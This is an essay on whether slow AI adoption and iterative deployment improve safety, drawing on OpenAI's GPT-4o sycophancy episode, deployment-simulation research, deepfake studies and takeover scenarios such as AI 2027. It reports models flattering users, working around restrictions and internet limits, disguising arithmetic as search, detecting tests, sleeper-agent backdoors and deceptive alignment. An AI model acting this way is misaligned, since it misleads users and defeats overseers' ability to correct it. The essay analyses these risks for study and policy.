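*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, rejects the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly. It argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can start using ChatGPT immediately without asking anyone.

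In a 2024 study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and people went on asking it questions when it returned.

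Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures don't distinguish access from use, or trivial uses from risky ones. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included software that transcribes their notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Before GPT-5, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose a thinking model on any given day. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly notes that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

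The 76% and the 12% probably measure different things, since "clinical decisions" could cover anything from checking a drug dose to choosing a treatment. Both figures are about two years old, and use has grown since. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on the narrower question of how deeply AI has entered ordinary work. Even in late 2026, few US employees used AI every day.

The average speed of adoption matters more for some risks than for others. Mass unemployment would require a large share of employers to replace workers, so slow average adoption does reduce that risk, but a serious accident could come from a single reckless company with many users. In *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that they do not rely on slow diffusion to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change.

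Limited access also no longer delays adoption as it did for the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. They still expect people to change their habits slowly, but regulators can no longer count on a long period in which few people have access. In their original essay, they accept that adoption could in principle become too rapid for regulators to intervene in time, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential work.

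### Danger before diffusion

The AI Futures Project's more serious objection applies even if hospitals, banks and factories take decades to adopt AI. In its scenario, the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face few of the usual obstacles because their staff know the technology well, have the newest models and need little permission to use them. If their models speed up AI research enough, the laboratories could produce an uncontrollable system before most of the economy has adopted the previous generation. The delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then come after the uncontrollable system had been built.

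In that case, slow adoption across the wider economy would be of limited use to alignment researchers. They need to find ways to supervise systems more capable than themselves, understand what happens inside a model, and predict how its behaviour will change in new situations, and they need to make enough progress before somebody builds a system that can escape human control. Ten years of slow adoption by insurance companies would not help if that system appeared in the second year. The AI Futures Project does think that monitoring and restricting models can buy useful time while they are still close to human ability, and in one version of its scenario even imperfect controls help humanity survive.

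Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because it involves classified systems and different incentives. The AI Futures Project replies that competition between militaries is a central reason to expect an arms race, and that the US military depends on the same companies as everyone else. By the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

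Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even a system improving itself in a laboratory would need real-world data, permission to act and people willing to rely on it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors, makes the disagreement clearer. Both sides consider AI a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. Both also think AI would stop being normal if such systems arrived and came into use within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build such a system without long experience of using AI in the world, and gaining that experience would slow progress. Their co-authors think automated research could get there much sooner.

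The AI Futures Project's best argument against that dependence on experience is that future AI may need less of it. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take the two decades that self-driving cars took. This weakens the case for very long delays, but faster learning would do less to shorten testing. Fatal crashes are rare, so a regulator needs many miles of driving to measure how often they happen, however quickly the system learned.

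Evidence from inside technology companies is mixed. OpenAI's automated "research intern" is a sign that laboratories are adopting AI early. But Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that many software teams already had AI writing nearly all their code but were releasing products only moderately faster, because people still had to do the work that was too hard to specify. He expects the same in AI research. He thinks these human bottlenecks help safety because they let people check what the AI is doing.

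The same reasoning has led Narayanan to take developments inside the laboratory more seriously. In 2025 he and Kapoor said they had barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. They also admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was such a break. By September he was describing a fully closed loop, with no people left in it, as the point where human control could fail. He thought it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. He still thinks outside bottlenecks would probably prevent superintelligence, but a rule against closing the loop would restrict how companies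 develop AI, well before any customer could decide whether to adopt it.

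## What can developers learn only from releasing their models?

Developers learn about many of a model's faults from people who use it for demanding work, and slow adoption and delayed release both reduce the number of those people. OpenAI's safety strategy partly depends on learning from use. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explains that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) to arrive in a sudden jump. It thought the only way to practise for that was to treat weak models as if they were dangerous, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

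In iterative deployment, a developer releases a model, watches how people use it and where it fails, looks for the cause, and changes the training, tests or safeguards before releasing the next version. This improves safety only if people's use reveals something the developer couldn't have found in its own tests, and if the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

### What a large number of users adds

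Some failures are too rare for testers to come across. If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week, although somebody would still have to notice it.

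Users also do things that testers rarely do. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an exchange that drew one user into delusions. A tester who spends an afternoon with a model won't get far into a conversation that long.

A model's mistake can look harmless until someone uses its output on something that matters. One ChatGPT user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, but didn't specify whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote one that removed whole rows, without suggesting that the user make a backup first. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone.

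That case comes from *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), in which an OpenAI researcher used AI models as judges to search millions of past conversations. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then tried to determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT kept giving a user the wrong location for an earthquake the user had just felt. In another, it warned a user against asking someone for money, then wrote a polished request for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams.

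OpenAI's staff could have found some of these faults, since employees lose spreadsheets too. But they probably wouldn't have asked about a local earthquake or, as another user did, for help making a girl they liked cry. Public release can reveal failures like these because users bring situations that a few thousand people who build AI for a living would be unlikely to think of.

Because the method starts from users whose mood gets worse, it could easily miss a model that harms people while pleasing them.

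### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model like that in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The cause was probably a change in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

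OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its standard tests generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the favourable results, and it launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when metrics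 looked good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

OpenAI did not really need a public release to find this fault. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and could have tested for it, and its own experts had some suspicion of the problem. More data of the kind it already had would not have helped, because the real users in the A/B test approved of the faulty model. User ratings had even helped to cause the fault. Public release added a large number of people who were free to complain about whatever bothered them, including things that OpenAI had not thought to measure.

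OpenAI did need wide use to learn how many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company says it had not fully recognised how common this had become, and that it had seen much less of it a year earlier. No internal test could have shown this change in the public's habits, which made the flattery more dangerous.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reuse some of what they learn from one release to test the next model before anyone uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast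 how often the new model will misbehave after release. It can then compare the forecast with the actual rate once the model is released.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half from one version to the next, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For behaviours that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

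For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version, because many rates hardly changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, which engineers may be able to remove.

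Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, but correctly identified nearly all of the conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could therefore pass nearly all of them.

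The method still depends on an earlier release. A company that had never had customers would have no conversations to replay, and one that waited a long time between releases would have only old ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give some idea of how much this matters in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, which tests forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with earlier OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to AI agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it is little help in predicting how models behave on longer tasks.

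The adoption gap causes a similar problem even when the conversations are recent. If people use a strong model mainly to draft emails, replaying their conversations will show how the next model drafts emails but reveal little about capabilities that hardly anyone uses yet. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, outside software built on OpenAI's models, and every conversation with an attached file, so their data is narrower than actual use.

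Even recent and varied conversations won't reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also can't account for requests that people will make only once they know a new model can fulfil them.

### Failures that came to light without customers

A company can also run the whole feedback loop internally. In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of staff a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task, which the existing tests had not predicted. The company stopped internal use, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to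 finish and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. The company then gave staff limited access again.

OpenAI rightly describes this as a success for iterative deployment, but no member of the public had to use the model. Staff supplied the long tasks and realistic working conditions that the tests had lacked. OpenAI also replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. A second model imitated the responses of the files and programs that the agent tried to use, so the agent couldn't damage anything. When another model was given a real session and a simulated one, it did little better than chance at identifying the real one.

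*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Several occurred during the company's own research and testing, so they did not require public release. But internal use did not ensure that anyone noticed them. Most of the cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It announced a new internal process for reporting safety problems only in September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

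Part of the problem was that developers rely on AI models to grade other models' work during training. In one case the grader did not consistently mark the misbehaviour as wrong, and a model that gets a good score for breaking a rule is more likely to break it again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing. The 19 cases can't show how common this behaviour is, since they include only what OpenAI found and chose to publish.

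A developer may be able to learn most of what it needs to know about agents from its own staff's use of them, as long as it checks what the agents did. This is less true of ordinary chatbots, because their failures depend much more on who is talking to them and why.

### Do the lessons apply to stronger models?

OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Some faults probably carry over. A company that learns to test for flattery can run the same test on every later model, but it is harder to know whether a good result means the same thing for each model.

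Training against a visible fault can remove the cause, or it can teach the model to avoid the fault only in situations like those in training. Either would improve test results. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Replayed conversations help with this for now, but graders looking for deception often rely on a model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, and a falling rate of detected misbehaviour would then be hard to interpret.

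Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the Substack thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model but saw the same weakness in its response. He thinks people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem for a planned release. Fixing each problem as it appears could make products safer without explaining why the models keep trying to get around their restrictions.

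Deceptive alignment would make the lessons even less reliable. A model too weak to escape human control has little to gain from trying, so more testing at that stage can't show whether it is honest or is behaving well only until an attempt could succeed.

People who favour iterative deployment reply that capability grows in steps. For a takeover to come without warning, a model with bad aims and every such model before it would have to hide those aims perfectly while still making plenty of mistakes at everything else. They expect misaligned systems to cause a series of growing failures long before one could take control. The 19 cases partly support this, since they are the kind of early warning the argument predicts. But a warning helps only if developers understand it before they build the next model. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within days, but some of the agents' misbehaviour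 took two or three months to discover. At the pace METR most recently estimated, the time horizon of the best models grows by almost 80% in three months.

Learning from failure also requires being able to recover from it. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it ran the model on its own computers, but it could not have withdrawn an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, or a system that had escaped its control. A long period without failures also can't rule out a rare one. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in N uses, a developer needs about 3N uses in which it doesn't happen. After three million safe uses, the true rate could still be close to one in a million. At that rate, a billion more uses would produce about a thousand failures. If a single failure would be catastrophic, a developer who collects evidence this way risks causing the catastrophe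 they are trying to rule out.

For that reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, rejects OpenAI's approach. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without causing extinction. It also objects to the idea that theory is unscientific until somebody builds the next model, since researchers can test a theory's predictions against what they can already observe.

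OpenAI says that if the risks become too great, it may keep a model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users or release only the tools the model produces, so its policy is less absolute than this criticism implies. OpenAI and MIRI still disagree about whether anyone will recognise in time that the risks have become too great. OpenAI expects to anticipate this from experience with earlier models, while MIRI thinks that experience could be misleading when it matters most.

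### Does capability itself depend on release?

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Reed (2026) doubts in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a developer could keep its models private and lose only the safety lessons, while still making the models more capable. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre cut off from the economy would then quickly produce superintelligence across every field. Such a system would have to learn from contact with real problems, which takes time and money.

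The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated AI could judge its progress only by its own tests, so its scores might keep rising while it got no better at the work the tests are meant to measure. Reed points to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The maintainers of that software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

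Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. They are good at programming partly because the internet contains a huge amount of code. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Even a model that learned more from each example would need some examples of the work itself.

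Simulation has a related problem. To simulate a negotiation or a product launch, a developer has to know how other people would respond, and often those people don't know themselves until they have to choose. Reed compares this to a twelve-hour board game. Players spend weeks planning alone for each game, and their plans usually fail within the first few minutes because the other players do something they didn't expect.

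If Reed is right, slow diffusion delays broad capability as well as its effects. A developer that kept its models to itself would slow its own progress, so it couldn't get far ahead of the public. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what happens inside laboratories, and that companies and governments with data about real work have more power over AI developers than they realise.

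*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the same question, gives two reasons to doubt this. Some skills, such as programming, may need little contact with the outside world, and a model that became extremely good at them might develop general abilities that let it learn other work quickly. Reed replies that researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell whether they had built a system that learns well. Reed's argument is plausible for running a large company, but less so for work that a computer can check. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry before any customer had used it.

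Even if Reed is right about superintelligence in every field, a system could become dangerous with a much narrower set of skills. Programming, finding software vulnerabilities and AI research are among the easiest skills to practise inside a laboratory, because their results are easy to check. The model that disproved the conjecture also found a way around the restrictions on its internet access, and it didn't need experience in the wider economy to do so.

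## Does gradual exposure prepare the public and governments?

Supporters of iterative deployment expect society, as well as developers, to learn from early releases. If people first encounter a weak version of a capability, they can form habits, write rules and build defences before a stronger version arrives.

Gradual exposure could make individuals better at resisting deception, lead institutions to develop rules and procedures, and make politicians more willing to act. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, people who are good at spotting fake videos may still elect a legislature that ignores AI.

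### Can people learn to resist deception?

Psychologists have tested the vaccine idea most directly on misinformation, where they call it inoculation or prebunking. A prebunking video warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, shows a harmless example of the trick and explains how it works. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six randomised trials of five such videos with 6,464 people, and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. Viewers got better at recognising tricks such as scapegoating and false dichotomies.

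The effects are usually small. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 19,735 people aged 45 and over watched either a prebunking video or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. The effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. At 0.2, the average viewer of the prebunking video would do better than about 58% of the people who watched Messi.

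The effects also fade. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that they last a week or more, and three months or more if people get reminders. It is unclear whether they change behaviour. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), advertisements aimed at 967,640 Twitter users made no meaningful difference to what people posted. But only about 7.5% of those users are likely to have seen a video, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

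Believing fewer false stories is also different from being better at spotting them, because a person who distrusts everything believes fewer false stories too. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of genuine items a person accepts, F is the share of fakes they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 50% of genuine headlines and 40% of fake ones has a d′ of about 0.25. If they become more suspicious and accept only 30% of genuine headlines and 22% of fake ones, they fall for fewer fakes, but their d′ is still about 0.25.

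Researchers disagree about whether prebunking improves people's judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, reports that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found it only made people more suspicious, and that a second team found the same with its own data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that it improved their judgement without making them more suspicious overall. But Stafford notes that they are proponents of inoculation reanalysing their own experiments.

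### Warnings about deepfakes

General warnings about AI have worked less well. A deepfake is an AI-made video or recording that appears to show someone saying or doing something they didn't. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 people a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Some saw a real recording and others a deepfake of it, and half of each group first read a warning that such fakes exist. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among those who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording.

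In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. The warning raised their belief that the footage was fake by 0.26 points. It also cut by 14 percentage points the share who afterwards correctly accepted that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

More recent experiments are slightly more encouraging. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, asked 1,012 Americans to rate 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images. People who had read tips believed the false headlines less than people who had read none (d between 0.38 and 0.55), but they also believed the real ones less (0.42 to 0.44). Tips specifically about AI images raised the median d′, a measure of how well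 people tell real headlines from false ones, from 0.25 to 0.40, while general tips about misinformation did not change it significantly.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a general reminder that deepfakes exist, using a video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. On a scale from −3 to 3, the reminder lowered viewers' belief in the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 when the video was real, even though they were no more likely to call it a fake. When the video was a deepfake, the reminder lowered belief from 2.14 to 0.73. The drop was larger for the deepfake, so the reminder may have done more good than harm, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

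These experiments gave people a short warning rather than years of living with AI-generated content, so they don't test gradual exposure itself. Ternovski and colleagues cite one study that comes a little closer, in which people got no better at identifying deepfakes over ten attempts. The vaccine comparison may also fail here. Guo and colleagues told people to look for hands with too many fingers and for garbled text, which are mistakes that better image generators don't make. People who learn to recognise AI-generated content by such mistakes may trust a stronger model's output more because the mistakes are missing.

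An example from Sudan shows how this could happen. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic leaked recording as AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91% distrusted the denial. The most common reason was that AI could not yet imitate several people talking over one another and sharing inside jokes. That reasoning was sound in 2023, but anyone who still relies on it would be easy to fool.

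Sudanese users also rejected a real deepfake, a recording of the head of the army seeming to order attacks on civilians. About 82% of 106 popular replies expressed distrust of the post, but only a tenth of the reasons people gave involved AI. More often, they distrusted the person who had posted it. These replies are a small and unrepresentative sample, but American experiments had similar results. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two surveys of 5,724 people in 2020, in which people tended to doubt a scandal if it hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. Judging a video by its source still works when fakes become perfect, but it also lets people dismiss true stories from sources they dislike.

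### Rules and procedures

OpenAI tried gradual exposure in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it had at first withheld. It released four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the pauses gave OpenAI and its partners time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. When the third version came out, the company wrote in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that malicious use of that version could change the plan to release the largest one.

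OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledges that the company couldn't be aware of every threat. GPT-2 was probably too weak to help attackers much, and OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse therefore gave people little information about how a more capable model would be used.

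OpenAI learned that automatic detectors had more trouble identifying text from larger models, but that training detectors on this text made them more accurate and robust. Defenders therefore gained most from access to the stronger model itself, which is a reason to give it to them before everyone else.

The most lasting result of GPT-2's staged release may have been the procedure itself. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute also staged the release of its own language model, Grover. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. Seven years later, the stakes were far higher when Anthropic followed a similar pattern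 by gradually widening access to Mythos Preview.

Staged release works only while the developer controls the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, but serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

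Legislators have responded to deepfakes too, mostly by requiring labels. More than two dozen US states have laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and most of these laws only require political actors to disclose that they used AI, according to *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (The American Prospect, 2026). The EU's AI Act also requires labels on deepfakes. But in Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, about half of the people who had read a warning and accepted that a video was fake still treated it as evidence of guilt. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,250 people, found that a specific warning reduced a deepfake's influence without removing it. Both papers used fictional cases, and people may be more careful about real ones. Still, early exposure led to rules that probably solve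 only part of the problem. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told The American Prospect that legislators will be "addressing yesterday's problems".

Rules written before a capability appears may address the wrong risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when the company fixes a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, rules that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its own policy fairly easily, but a legislature can't easily revise a law. Amodei therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, hoping that the information would help legislators write more precise rules later. Probably the best argument that exposure helps institutions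 is that they can prepare to collect evidence early but need to see a capability before they can regulate it well.

### Are politicians more willing to act?

Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

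During the same autumn, President Donald Trump changed how he described AI risk much more than he changed his position on regulation. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

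The evidence doesn't establish that several years of public chatbots caused all this. A single poll can't show whether opinion has changed, let alone why. To isolate the effect of exposure, pollsters would have to follow the same people as they started using AI, or compare users with similar people who don't use it. Most employees still don't use AI every day, so much of the worry probably comes from news coverage or fears about jobs rather than heavy personal use. Trump's shift came while OpenAI was publishing cases of its agents misbehaving and candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections, either of which could also have influenced him.

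Amodei's more specific account of policymakers doesn't fit well with the idea that gradual exposure prepares governments. He writes that for years most of them saw AI as a mundane technology, perhaps comparable to the latest consumer app, and that he found it hard to persuade them to do more than leave it alone. He thinks they became unusually open to action after Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to cybersecurity, and as a public backlash grew. Amodei talks to these policymakers, but he also wants them to pass Anthropic's proposals, so he has a reason to describe the moment as an opportunity. If he is right, years of contact with weaker models reassured policymakers, and one alarming jump in capability changed their minds.

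### Habituation and false alarms

Repeated mild exposure can also make people stop reacting, which psychologists call habituation. The polls show little sign that Americans have stopped worrying about AI, but worry doesn't always change what people do. For example, users went back to Grok after it called itself "MechaHitler". If a model misbehaves every few weeks and nothing terrible follows, the next incident may seem normal even if it is much more serious.

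False alarms can do similar damage to warnings. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose warnings prove right 80% of the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings prove right 20% of the time. After two warnings with no visible harm, the official should put the chance that the company is a good forecaster at:

0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 6%

The official would then think a third warning had only about a 24% chance of being right. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a reasonable person can start to disregard warnings. The official also can't easily distinguish a false alarm from a precaution that worked. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 looks excessive to many people now, partly because nothing bad happened.

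Even officials who take every warning seriously may act too slowly. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind AI's progress. At the pace METR measured, a law written for the models available when drafting began could be badly out of date by the time it takes effect.

### Using a model and reading about it

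Some advocates of openness think direct access to a model is the most important kind of transparency, because people learn much more from using a model than from reading test results and general descriptions. Users can try it on questions they understand well and check a developer's claims without relying on what the developer chooses to publish. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, users recognised a problem within days that the company's own tests had missed.

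But people learn only about the capabilities they use. Before GPT-5 chose automatically when to think, hardly any free ChatGPT users selected a thinking model, so most judged AI by weaker models than they could have used. The adoption gap makes direct experience misleading, usually by making AI seem less capable than it is. Safeguards can have the same effect. Someone who uses Fable 5 every day won't discover what models of its class can do to software, because it doesn't handle those requests.

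Most governments could learn about that capability only from what Anthropic and partners such as Mozilla published, yet Amodei counts it among the reasons policymakers became open to action. Published reports can therefore make governments more willing to act even when they can't use the model themselves, at least if outsiders confirm the findings. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox were more convincing than a company's statement that its own product was dangerous. If nobody outside the developer can use a model, outsiders can't provide that confirmation, and the public has to decide how far to trust a company that profits from the model and may also want to influence its regulation.

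## Is delaying public release safer if the developer keeps using the model?

Delaying a model's release keeps it from the public but not from its developer. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks before the public got a model of the same class, and a developer can use such a model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland's *Beware delaying public deployment* (July 2026) argues that such delays may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tentatively recommends not delaying a release unless the developer also slows AI development and internal use.

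### How a private model could shape its successors

Lifland is mainly worried about an AI takeover, either by a misaligned system or by a small group using an obedient one. In a simplified version of the argument, a company starts using a new model internally, and it does AI research that leads to a stronger model. The company releases the stronger model. If that model is able and willing to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to develop the next model, and the cycle repeats.

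By the time developers test a new model just before release, an earlier model has already influenced its aims, even though the disaster in this story comes after release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) lists generating training data and designing reward models among the jobs that AI could do in building its successors. A reward model scores a new model's answers during training, so a mistake in it can change what the new model tries to do.

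Delaney and Acharya also describe a 2024 experiment with "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden flaw can survive testing. But researchers planted the flaw deliberately, so the experiment is not good evidence that a model would plant one in its successor.

In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates its company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030. Lifland thinks people would have to intervene before Agent-5 reached that position, years before anyone died.

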